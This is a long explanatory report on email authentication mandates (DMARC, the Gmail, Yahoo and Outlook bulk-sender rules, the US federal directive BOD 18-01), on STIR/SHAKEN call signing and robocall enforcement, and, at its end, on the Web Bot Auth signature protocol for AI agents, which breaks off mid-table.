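In the spring of 2014, criminals sent millions of people phishing messages that appeared to come from Yahoo users they knew. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), from the DMARC consortium, explains that the criminals had secretly collected data on who knew whom, which made the messages convincing. In early April, Yahoo changed its DMARC policy for yahoo.com to p=reject. Bird's *Yahoo's bold move changing DMARC policy from report to reject* quotes Yahoo executive Jeff Bonforte, who wrote that the company had asked all other mail services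 to reject mail that appeared to come from a Yahoo user but lacked Yahoo's signature. Many of the largest services already acted on such requests, and Yahoo reported that the forgeries almost stopped overnight. AOL faced a similar attack and adopted the same policy on 22 April.

A strict policy suited PayPal, which wrote directly to its customers, but Yahoo's users also posted to mailing lists, whose messages typically fail DMARC. John Levine, who ran lists for a church, described the result in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014). When a church member posted from a yahoo.com address, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused the copies that the list sent to their users. List software removes addresses that repeatedly bounce messages, so a Gmail user could lose a subscription because a Yahoo user had posted.

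Mail services rejected messages from Levine's lists even though the lists had carried no spam for years and used SPF and DKIM correctly. Supporters of DMARC had argued that the services knew which senders were genuine mailing lists and would let their messages through.

Yahoo knew of about 30,000 affected sending services and considered the necessary changes "not terribly difficult to implement". Miles Fidelman, who quoted that statement on a mailing list for network operators, compared Yahoo's policy to a denial-of-service attack on a system he ran. Laszlo (2014) replied that Yahoo did not want the messages and had made that clear. But the policy also led Gmail and Comcast to refuse messages that their own users had signed up for. AOL did express sincere regret to legitimate senders, but Hale (2014), who quoted the statement in *AOL Mail updates DMARC policy to 'reject'*, did not believe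 it.

List operators had to adapt. Spam Resource's *AOL adopts new DMARC policy* (2014) reported that AOL advised them to put the list's address in the From line and the author's in the Reply-To line. The Apache Software Foundation altered messages on about half its lists. Its *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages* describes a 30-line program that looked up the author's DMARC policy and, if it was p=reject, added ".INVALID" to the address and removed the DKIM signature. In 2004 Apache's refusal had helped to stop Microsoft's Sender ID at the IETF, but ten years later mailbox providers could enforce DMARC without Apache's agreement, and Apache rewrote its software to accommodate them.

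The IETF formed a working group in August 2014 to deal with the damage. *DMARC Indirect Email Interop Issues* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) catalogued the workarounds, all of which had drawbacks. Changing the From line makes it harder to reply to the author and partly defeats the purpose of DMARC. Wrapping the original message inside a new one makes it hard to read on many phones. A mailing list can stop altering messages, but its members may rely on the subject tags and footers. It can also turn away people whose domains have strict policies, but they may complain of unfair exclusion. Receivers can keep their own lists of trustworthy forwarders, but this is easier for a large provider with plenty of data than for a small one.

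Engineers also developed a more ambitious remedy called Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Under ARC, a mailing list checks each message on arrival, records the result in a header and signs that record. The final receiver can then see that the message passed authentication before the list altered it. But the receiver has to decide whether to trust the list, since a fraudster can sign a false record too.

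Yahoo kept its policy, and in October 2015 it announced the same change for two more of its domains, this time with four weeks' notice.

### What bulk senders had to do

Yahoo's 2014 policy protected Yahoo's own name. The later rules penalised other organisations for failing to authenticate their own mail.

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Gmail product manager Kumaran (2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had since fallen by 75%. Kumaran also announced much fuller requirements for bulk senders from February 2024, which Yahoo endorsed in the same announcement. Microsoft followed in April 2025 with a rule for its consumer service, Outlook.com, which also covers Hotmail and Live addresses.

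| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement began | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more in a day | "Significant volume", with no figure | About 5,000 messages or more in a day |
| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both |
| DMARC | At least p=none, with SPF or DKIM aligned | A published record | At least p=none, with SPF or DKIM aligned |
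| Complaints | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% | Continuous review | No published limit in the rule |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, honoured within 48 hours | One click, honoured within two days | A clear and easy method |

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that the company adds up all messages from the same primary domain when it decides who is a bulk sender, so a shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a promotions subdomain qualifies. A domain that reaches the threshold on one day remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo's *FAQs* give no numerical threshold, and Yahoo includes forged messages in its count, so a forger could help push a domain into the bulk category. Yahoo advises owners with this problem to publish an enforcing policy.

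The complaint limit caps the share of messages that users report as spam. A shop that sends 10,000 messages to Gmail in a day should keep complaints below 10 and never let them reach 30. Authentication makes this limit practical because it lets Google attribute complaints to a domain whose owner cannot easily disown the mail.

To support one-click unsubscribing, the sender puts a special web address in the message's header. Gmail or Yahoo can then show a button next to the sender's name, and pressing it removes the user from that mailing list. A link to a preferences page does not meet Google's requirement. Password resets, order confirmations and similar messages are exempt.

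The providers therefore combined standards written elsewhere with their own terms. SPF, DKIM, DMARC and one-click unsubscribing already had public specifications, but Google chose the 5,000-message threshold and the complaint limit. Kumaran described enforcing a clear complaint limit as an industry first. The providers thus introduced rules about how senders should behave together with the requirement to prove who sent a message.

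### From temporary errors to rejection

Google tightened enforcement in stages. Emercury's *Are Your Emails Safe?*, a guide from an email marketing company, repeats Google's original timetable. In February 2024, bulk senders would get temporary errors on a small percentage of the messages that broke the rules. After a temporary error, the sending server can try again later, and Google's error code identifies the fault. In April 2024, Google would start rejecting a percentage of the offending messages and gradually raise that percentage. If three quarters of a sender's mail met the rules, Google would reject only some of the remaining quarter.

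Google and Yahoo delayed the unsubscribe rule until June 2024. That month, Google also stopped helping bulk senders with delivery problems if their complaint rate was above 0.3%. Senders become eligible again after seven consecutive days below that level. In November 2025, Google began "ramping up" enforcement, temporarily or permanently rejecting more mail that breaks the rules.

Google's wording makes publishing a DMARC record compulsory, but the penalty for omitting one is lighter than for failing SPF or DKIM. Mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or whose From line doesn't match either result, may go to the spam folder or bounce. For a missing DMARC record, the table of penalties in Google's FAQ lists only the loss of support. The FAQ's error codes also include a temporary refusal for that fault, but no permanent rejection, whereas failed SPF and DKIM checks have permanent rejection codes.

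Microsoft moved faster. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced the company's rule on 2 April 2025 and changed the penalty on 29 April, less than a week before the rule took effect on 5 May. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft as explaining that it decided to reject failing mail so that neither sender nor recipient would wonder why a message was in the junk folder. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent, however. *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a later possibility, whereas *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* tells senders that Microsoft has rejected their message.

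Google and Microsoft both exempt mail to their business customers. Google's rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not to its paid Workspace service. When a reader asked Microsoft about business accounts, the company replied that large organisations have complex mail flows that can break DMARC, and that it would eventually extend the rule to them.

### What changed, and how much the mandates caused

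Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays from Forbes three figures that Google published on the effect of its rules: Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer such messages were sent in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, the total fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion. The reduction was about 0.7 billion messages a day, compared with the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day that Gmail was already blocking in 2023.

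Google's figures are good evidence that senders changed their systems, but they do not measure how much fraud the rules prevented. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when an honest shop sets up DKIM, even if nobody was forging its mail. It also falls when a spammer registers a domain and authenticates everything sent from it.

Fewer scams reached Gmail users in 2024, but Google credited security features launched that year rather than the new sender rules. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that users had complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, and that the new features included a language model that blocked 20% more spam than before. Because the new filters and sender rules arrived together, comparing 2023 with 2024 cannot separate their effects.

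DNS records provide a check that does not depend on Google. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) analyses daily scans of the million most popular domains, from a project that Berezin runs at an email marketing company and whose results are openly published. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of the domains had a DMARC record, about twice the share that Czybik and colleagues found in May 2023.

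That doubling alone doesn't prove that the mandates worked, since DMARC was already spreading quickly. The number of active domains with DMARC grew by about 30% in the year before the announcement. Three more years of growth at that rate would have raised the share of popular domains with DMARC from 22.6% to about 50%, slightly more than the scan found. This isn't a forecast of adoption without the rules, because growth would probably have slowed anyway as the keenest owners finished adopting.

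The timing of adoption is better evidence. Berezin's adoption curve has a visible step in 2024, and the rush Valimail counted came just as Google and Yahoo started enforcement. A stronger test would compare domains just above Google's threshold with similar ones just below it, but outsiders cannot see how much mail each domain sends to Gmail.

Only 46.9% of the domains with DMARC in July 2026 had an enforcing policy that applied to all their mail. The share had dropped by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The commonest record, which 58,064 domains published in exactly this form, was:

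`v=DMARC1; p=none;`

Another 32,682 domains had the same record without the final semicolon. Together, the two versions make up a fifth of the total, and neither gives an address for reports.

Berezin concludes that the mandates got domain owners to publish policies but not to enforce them. The percentages support this, since more than half of the owners with a record still request no enforcement. Enforcement has nonetheless grown a good deal since 2017, from 1% of the top million domains to roughly 21%, or about 215,000 domains.

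### Why the penalty bought only the minimum

The invented example of adoption shows how a penalty produces this result. Joining cost a domain owner 100 and brought a benefit of 20 plus 200 times the share *x* of owners who had already joined. Now suppose that the owner sends mail worth *V*, and that gatekeepers refuse a share *r* of it unless the owner authenticates. The owner joins when

20 + 200*x* + *rV* > 100

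If an owner's mail is worth 1,000 and 40% of it would be refused without authentication, authenticating saves 400. Even if nobody else has joined, the owner's total gain is 420, which is 320 more than the cost of 100. Refusing just over 8% of the mail would be enough to make joining worthwhile for this owner. An owner whose mail is worth only 100 would save 40 at the 40% rate, and its total gain would not cover the cost until a fifth of other owners had joined.

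After joining, the owner must choose a policy. Suppose an enforcing policy costs the owner a further 150, because they must find every legitimate source of mail and risk losing some of it. The owner gains only 30 more, because most of the benefit goes to people who would have received the forgeries.

| Choice, if nobody else has joined | Cost | Benefit | Value of refused mail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
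| No authentication | 0 | 0 | 400 | −400 |
| Authentication with p=none | 100 | 20 | 0 | −80 |
| Authentication with an enforcing policy | 250 | 50 | 0 | −200 |

The owner chooses p=none because meeting the minimum removes the penalty, which leaves no reason to do more. Enforcement would become worthwhile only if the gatekeepers refused more than 12% of the mail from owners who stay at p=none.

The providers have good reason to hesitate to require p=reject from everyone, because it would repeat the mailing list failures of 2014 on a much larger scale. Microsoft said it wants stricter authentication over time "without causing major email disruptions". Google expects to eventually require both SPF and DKIM to align with the From line, which would make authentication more reliable but still permit p=none.

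Yahoo may also reward a company that has an enforcing policy and a good reputation by displaying its logo beside its bulk mail. This gives a well-known brand a reason of its own to enforce, but the logo is probably worth little to a dentist who sends appointment reminders.

A domain with a p=none record may also have some protection against forgery at Gmail. Google can refuse a bulk sender's mail when the From line does not align with SPF or DKIM, whatever policy the domain owner has published. It may therefore refuse a forged message even though the owner asked for no action, in which case Google rather than the owner decides how to treat the forgery.

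### Who paid

Many bulk senders could comply with little effort or expense. Kumaran noted that many already met most of the requirements. The specifications are free to use, and Google gave four months' notice before it began to delay any mail. When a message bounces, the sender usually learns why from the error code. Operators of blocked web crawlers usually get less explanation.

Some senders followed the rules and still had trouble. In a 2026 workshop paper, *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic investigated reports that receivers had rejected correctly authenticated mail. Over four months they sent 109,649 identical test messages, all with valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC settings, from six domains to accounts hosted by Microsoft and Google. They varied the DKIM key length and the sending domain's DNS provider, and counted how often the receiver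 reported a temporary error in checking the signature.

| Length of DKIM key | DNS run by Amazon | DNS run by Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | No errors | No errors |
| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

Every error occurred at Microsoft. A longer key needs a longer DNS reply, and replies over 512 bytes require an extension to the original DNS rules. Amazon's replies also contain extra information, which took those with 2,048-bit keys over the limit. The researchers found that a DNS server in Microsoft's mail system did not support the extension, and they consider this the likely cause. Senders could avoid the errors by using shorter, less secure keys, but Yahoo recommends 2,048 bits. A sender who followed Yahoo's advice could therefore lose mail because of a fault at Microsoft.

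Microsoft's rule also goes further than DMARC, because it requires both SPF and DKIM to pass. In March 2026, kho_dxc asked for help with a public service that sent 20,000 to 25,000 notices a day (*Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*, 2026). Many had started to bounce because DKIM failed, although SPF and DMARC passed. Someone who replied could not understand why the problem had appeared only then, almost a year after the rule took effect.

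Recipients can lose mail without knowing why. A reader who commented on Microsoft's announcement had forwarded mail from a personal domain to Outlook.com for more than 20 years. After buying event tickets, the reader never received the message needed to verify the account, and suspected that Outlook had bounced it. This is unconfirmed, but forwarding is known to cause problems for these checks. The reader could not see any error code or fix the sender's settings.

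Senders who object to a decision can appeal only to the company that made it. Google accepts requests for help from bulk senders that meet all its requirements, including the complaint limit. Microsoft warns that it may be unable to help senders who don't comply with its policies. Yahoo reviews requests but doesn't promise delivery.

Small operators can have trouble delivering mail even when the bulk-sender rules don't apply to them. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family members, commented on Berezin's article that Gmail usually marked the family's mail as spam and Hotmail claimed to have blocked it. Kamath feared that an enforcing DMARC policy would make things worse and had no time to process DMARC reports. A family sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, so these problems come from the providers' general filtering. Berezin replied that Microsoft sometimes removes small senders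 from its internal block list, but that a request may get no answer or only a standard reply.

Fewer organisations now run their own mail. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that accept mail had their own servers, but by July 2026 only 22.4% did. Google Workspace received the mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%, 38.6% together. The next largest provider that Berezin could identify had 1.9%. Jukka Ruohonen, commenting on the article, recalled finding about a quarter of popular domains with the same two companies, a figure Berezin dates to November 2019. The move to Google and Microsoft was therefore well under way before the mandates. The rules may add to it by making independent mail servers harder to run, but the scans cannot show how much.

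The 38.6% figure counts domains rather than people, and most of those domains belong to business customers, whom Google and Microsoft have exempted from the 2024 rules. It therefore doesn't measure the power behind those rules. Google's power over bulk senders comes from its consumer service, which had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024. If the companies extend their rules to business mail, as Microsoft intends to do, their power over senders will come from both consumer and business customers.

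The best defence of the mandates is that twenty years of voluntary adoption had left hundreds of millions of people exposed to forgeries that cheap, well-tested methods could detect. The strongest direct evidence that forgeries fell comes from PayPal's arrangements and Yahoo's 2014 policy, under which receivers rejected mail that failed the checks. For the 2024 rules, which required only p=none, the evidence shows a large increase in authentication, but the reduction in fraud is uncertain.

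### The IETF's standard arrives in 2026

The IETF published DMARC as a proposed standard, RFC 9989, on 19 May 2026, according to its official record. The document replaces the consortium's 2015 specification. Microsoft, the last of the three providers to act, had by then been enforcing its rule for a year. Todd Herr of Valimail edited the standard with John Levine, the list operator who had protested against Yahoo's policy in 2014.

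In RFC 9989, Herr and Levine (2026) side with the mailing lists. They write that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish p=reject, and that receivers must not reject a message solely because the sending domain has that policy. Receivers should consider other evidence, such as the domain's normal sending patterns, and if they have none, treat the message as suspicious rather than refuse it. Yahoo's FAQ, written while the 2015 specification was current, describes the opposite practice. Yahoo publishes p=reject for its own users and rejects mail that fails another domain's p=reject policy.

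The standard cannot make Yahoo change. Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers make allowances for mailing lists and that their advice is unlikely to change this. All mailing list software now rewrites the From line in some way, and operators treat this as "a fact of life". ARC was meant to make such rewriting unnecessary but is not widely used, although Google requires ARC headers on forwarded and mailing list messages.

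## Authentication ordered by government in US federal email and telephone calls

In 2024, Gmail and Yahoo asked bulk senders only for a DMARC policy of p=none. More than six years earlier, the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to reach p=reject, and most of their domains did within about a year. After that order, Congress required telephone companies to sign calls. Five years after the first deadline, only about half of calls arrive with a signature, and many illegal calls are signed too.

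### What the email directive required

Since 2014 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has had the power to issue "binding operational directives", which are compulsory security orders to civilian federal agencies. It issued one on email and web security on 16 October 2017. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, the official text from the department's cybersecurity agency, set these deadlines for email:

| Time after the order | What agencies had to do |
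|---|---|
| 30 days | Send DHS a plan |
| 90 days | Publish SPF and DMARC records for every registered domain, with at least p=none and an address for reports, and offer encryption for incoming mail |
| 120 days | Turn off several outdated encryption methods on mail servers |
| One year | Set p=reject for every registered domain and every host that sends mail |

The directive also set rules for websites, such as requiring HTTPS. It covered systems that contractors ran for agencies, but exempted national security systems and some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It set no fines for noncompliance. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days until they finished, and DHS scanned their domains to check compliance.

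The directive describes DKIM in its background section, and the accompanying guidance recommends it for domains that send mail, but the required actions do not include it. An agency could therefore comply with SPF and DMARC alone, although its forwarded mail would then tend to fail authentication.

Under the directive, p=none was a temporary stage. Agencies had to give an address for reports from the start, so they could spend the next nine months finding legitimate servers that failed authentication. The 2024 sender rules, by contrast, let a domain owner stay at p=none and never receive a report.

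### How far the agencies got

*The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026), a study comparing Chilean cybersecurity with that of other countries, reports that DMARC adoption across US federal agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. It cites no separate source for these figures, and counts from the time differ somewhat. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives figures from Agari, an email security company. *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*, from Agari's competitor Proofpoint, covers 1,311 domains on a government list.

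| Date | Count by | Domains with DMARC | Domains meeting the final requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Agari | About 18% | Under 10% at p=reject |
| October 2017 | Proofpoint | 20% | Not given |
| October 2018 | Agari | 85% | At least 74% at p=reject |
| October 2018 | Proofpoint | 74% | 60.5% compliant on SPF and DMARC |

The starting point was therefore probably nearer 20% than 14%. SecurityWeek (2018) reported that many agencies missed the one-year deadline, but an eventual figure above 90% is plausible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed DHS scans from May 2019, nineteen months after the order. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that agencies had met each email and web requirement on about 83% to 99% of their domains.

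Full compliance was much rarer. In October 2018, only six of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis (7%) met every requirement on every domain. The number was the same in May 2019, because three agencies had finished the work and three others had stopped complying fully. Some agencies had a great deal to fix. One ran 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. An agency could fall out of compliance by launching a new site that did not meet the rules.

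Even so, the order achieved far more than advice had. NIST had recommended the same email standards to agencies in September 2016, and a year later about four in five federal domains still had no DMARC record. DMARC adoption also grew slowly among popular domains outside the government, from 4.6% in October 2017 to 22.6% in May 2023. Adoption among federal domains rose much more in twelve months, and most adopted a policy asking receivers to reject forged email.

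### Why a closed group helped

DHS knew which agencies it was regulating. GAO reports that the department tracked 99 civilian agencies, whose DMARC records anyone could look up in the DNS, so DHS could tell which agency to contact when a domain had no record.

Other domain owners can stop at p=none when enforcement isn't worthwhile for them. The order also required federal agencies to move to p=reject regardless, and they could not opt out. Many agencies struggled with DMARC's complexity, so DHS arranged training through a non-profit organisation.

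But DHS controlled only the sending side. A p=reject policy stops a forged message only if the receiving service applies the policy, and most people get their mail from private companies. The directive worked as well as it did partly because Gmail, Yahoo and others already honoured such policies. Suppliers also limited the government's power. More than 50 agencies depended on email vendors that gave them no way to turn off an outdated encryption method, so DHS had to grant a temporary exception in September 2018.

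The Netherlands applied milder pressure. Since 2018, central government IT projects there have had to use DMARC and other listed standards or explain publicly why they don't. Mellafe reports that more than 95% of central government domains have DMARC, but this figure is only a rough guide because a table in the paper also gives it as the share of organisations that publish a contact for reporting security flaws. If it is about right, the prospect of a public explanation was enough to get most Dutch ministries to adopt DMARC, though they are a small group and answer to the government. In Chile, where government advice on email authentication is voluntary, Mellafe puts DMARC adoption on government domains at around 12%.

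Critics of the US directive argued that it addressed the wrong problem. Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* objected that DMARC does not solve phishing and that attackers routinely get around it. Lookalike domains are one way around it. Thomas McDermott, a DHS cyber policy official, conceded that email attacks would continue but replied that the agencies had "meaningfully reduced exposure and risk", according to ExecutiveGov. Both positions are consistent with how DMARC works. The published counts show how many agencies adopted it but do not measure how much fraud it prevented.

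### How a carrier signs a call

A telephone caller can often make a different number appear on the recipient's screen, a practice called spoofing. Some spoofing is legitimate, as when a business displays its main number on calls from every desk. But fraudsters use it to pose as banks or government offices, often in robocalls, which are automated calls that typically play a recorded message.

Engineers developed the remedy before Congress took it up. An IETF working group called STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) wrote protocols for signing calls. Two industry bodies, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, then wrote a specification called SHAKEN for how telephone companies should use them. The combined system is known as STIR/SHAKEN. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US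 telephone companies, to make carriers adopt it.

Suppose a clinic calls a patient. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules, explains what should happen:

1. The clinic's carrier prepares the message that sets up the call. It adds a short record with the calling number, the carrier's own name and a grade of A, B or C, and signs the record with its private key.
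2. The record travels with the call in a header called Identity, together with the web address of the carrier's public key.
3. Other carriers along the route pass the header on.
4. The patient's carrier fetches the key and checks the signature. It can use the result when it decides whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

This is close to how DKIM works, except that a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers and can't just publish its own key. To get a certificate, it must first obtain a token from the administrator, iconectiv. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions and can take a carrier's token away. Telephone companies therefore have a register of approved signers, which email never had. A carrier may hire another company to do the signing, but it must choose the grade itself and use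 its own certificate.

The grade, which the industry calls an attestation level, tells the patient's carrier how much the clinic's carrier knows about the caller.

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, it can identify its customer, and it has verified that the customer may use the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the right to the number |
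| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

None of the levels means the caller is honest. A fraudster who gives a carrier real identification and rents a number can correctly receive an A, and a C does not prove that the number is false.

### Who has to sign, and where signatures disappear

The TRACED Act set a deadline of 30 June 2021. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer got two more years, but the FCC cut that extension to one year for those without their own network facilities, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. It later extended the authentication requirement to companies that bring foreign calls into the United States and to some of the carriers that relay calls between other carriers.

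The largest remaining exemption is for networks that do not use internet technology, because STIR/SHAKEN does not work on them. Many resellers are also exempt because they do not control the equipment that would sign the calls, and the FCC acknowledges that the industry is confused about which companies this covers. Nine companies claim a third exemption, for small satellite carriers.

Carriers that cannot obtain a token are also exempt. FCC staff reviewed 338 filings that relied on this exemption and were not satisfied with the explanations. In 272 of the filings, the company gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption. The FCC now proposes to abolish the token exemption.

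Older telephone circuits have no place for the Identity header, so a call that crosses one loses its signature even when the carriers at both ends sign every call and use modern equipment. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% where smaller carriers were involved. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) that some carriers deliberately choose routes with older segments to hide that they had signed the calls.

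In 2025 the FCC proposed to require authentication on older networks too. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* explains that the agency wanted to accept certain ATIS standards as sufficient and to require intermediate carriers to pass on the authentication data unaltered. ATIS had written the standards, but it told the FCC that standards "are not a proxy for regulations" and that the agency should check for itself whether they were suitable for a mandate. The alternative is for companies to retire the old equipment, which the FCC (2026) made easier in March 2026.

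TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the latest share of calls that arrive signed at 54.8%, the highest the company has recorded. The figure comes from hundreds of carriers that use its products, so it may not match the national share. TransNexus started publishing in April 2021, two months before the first deadline, so its series cannot show how many calls carriers would have signed without the law. The law clearly produced far less coverage than the email directive did. It applied to thousands of companies and exempted the networks where signatures get lost.

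### Signed robocalls

In August 2026, calls with an A were much less likely to be robocalls than calls with a C, according to TransNexus. But there were many more of them. The last column of this table works out what the company's percentages mean for 10,000 calls:

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the level | Robocalls in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
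| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

The three levels add up to 47.5% of calls, less than the 54.8% total, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. A carrier that blocked every C call would stop 62 robocalls, but it would miss 76 robocalls signed at other levels and block 738 calls that were not robocalls. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and be blocked or marked as spam.

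Numeracle, a caller identity company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. None of these calls should have had an A, since the callers had no right to the numbers. Both organisations were arguing for stricter rules, but TNS also reported that smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with about 8% for some of the largest carriers.

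In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A attestation to 3,978 robocalls that used spoofed numbers and played a fake message in an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. The signatures were genuine and correctly identified Lingo as the carrier, but Lingo's statement that its customer had a verified right to the numbers was false. The FCC found that Lingo had simply accepted the customer's word.

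Honest carriers can also assign the wrong grade, because the carrier that signs a call may know little about the caller. A business may rent its numbers from one company and make its calls through another. It may also buy its service through a chain of resellers, in which case the carrier knows only the reseller it sold to.

Other carriers have a reason not to ask who is calling. Numeracle points out that they earn money from call volume, whoever makes the calls. ZipDX, a conferencing company that monitors robocalls, calculated that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The National Consumer Law Center complained that companies kept accepting scam calls from one provider, SK Teleco, after repeated traces had shown them where the calls came from. The signing system had made the source easier to find, but this had little effect while other carriers were willing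 to do business with that source.

### Enforcement and the FCC's reply

The FCC's strongest penalty is to remove a carrier from its robocall mitigation database, because other providers must then refuse the carrier's calls. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), every provider must file a description of how it deals with robocalls, whether or not it has to sign its calls. Other providers may take calls directly only from companies in the database, which has over 11,000 filings. Removal resembles Gmail's refusal of unauthenticated mail, except that a public agency decides whom to exclude and the law requires other providers to comply.

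The agency used these powers more often in 2025. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News Regulatory Update* (2025) reported that it took action over deficient database filings in September. STI-GA (2026) reports that many carriers lost or gained authorisation to sign during the year because of FCC enforcement and other orders. Robocallers who can get real numbers do not need to fake them, and the FCC (2025) found that robocallers were bypassing the signing rules by using internet telephone companies that get numbers directly. In December it tightened the conditions for those companies.

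Yet excluded companies can return under new names, and many carriers that deserve exclusion are still in business. In its May 2026 notice, the FCC accepted the evidence that signatures were unreliable. Its two main explanations are in some tension: in one place it blamed vague criteria for the three levels, and in another it blamed carriers acting in bad faith.

It proposed remedies for both. The FCC would write the levels into its own rules, with specific tests for each. Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the level, since they know the most. Every carrier would also have to collect and verify details about the companies that send it calls, such as their owners and any recent investigations, and stop serving those that are likely sources of illegal calls.

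Regulators argue that bad signing calls for better enforcement rather than abandoning signatures, which also help investigators trace calls and help carriers decide what to block. Commissioner Olivia Trusty agreed that carriers had applied the system inconsistently and that the uneven results had undermined trust, but she still considered it important to strengthen the system (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The TransNexus figures give the regulators' argument some support. A call with C attestation is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one with A attestation, so the levels carry information even though some carriers abuse them.

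Complaint data give weaker support. The FCC received 906,622 informal robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. Call blocking and other measures expanded over the same years, so it is unknown how much of the decrease came from signatures.

Stricter attestation would not stop a caller who has every right to a number from lying to the person who answers. When the FCC (2025) proposed that phones should display verified caller names, it acknowledged that authentication often does not tell people who is calling. A verified name would help them decide whether to answer and would make the caller easier to find afterwards, but it would not show whether the call was honest.

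The FCC put its 2026 proposals out for public comment. It also asked whether outsiders should be able to appeal to the FCC when STI-GA declines to investigate a carrier or revoke its token. By contrast, a sender whose mail Google rejects can appeal only to Google.

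## Web Bot Auth and the IETF working group

Cloudflare began accepting signatures from AI agents in July 2025 under a protocol called Web Bot Auth, more than a year before an IETF working group adopted the protocol as its own draft. With telephone calls, by contrast, engineers wrote the specification for signatures before Congress required carriers to use it. The Web Bot Auth draft lets a website recognise the same operator from one visit to the next, but it leaves others to decide which operators to let in.

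### One signed request

Suppose that the agent looking for walking boots in size 42 has an operator who holds the domain agent.example, and that the shop is at shop.example. The operator generates a key pair, keeps the private key on its own servers, and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory. By default, every operator puts this file at the same place on its domain:

`https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

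The agent then sends its request. This example follows the format that Meunier and Major set out in the September 2026 draft, with dots in place of the rest of two long values:

```
GET /boots/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796472000;
    expires=1796472060;keyid="k7Rw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
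Signature: sig1=:Zm9v...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for the page /boots/42. The Signature-Agent header gives the location where the shop can find the operator's keys, and the Signature header contains the signature. Signature-Input specifies what the signature covers and how long it is valid. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" connects the three headers.

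| Item in Signature-Input | Meaning | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| "@method" | The type of request: GET fetches a page, while POST submits something, such as an order | No |
| "@authority" | The site's domain, shop.example | Yes, unless the agent signs the full web address instead |
| "@path" | The page, /boots/42 | No |
| "signature-agent" | The address that leads to the operator's keys | Yes |
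| created and expires | Start and end times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 (here noon UTC on 5 December 2026 and one minute later) | Yes |
| keyid | A fingerprint calculated from the public key, which shows the shop which key to use | Yes |
| tag | A label that separates these signatures from those for other purposes | Yes |

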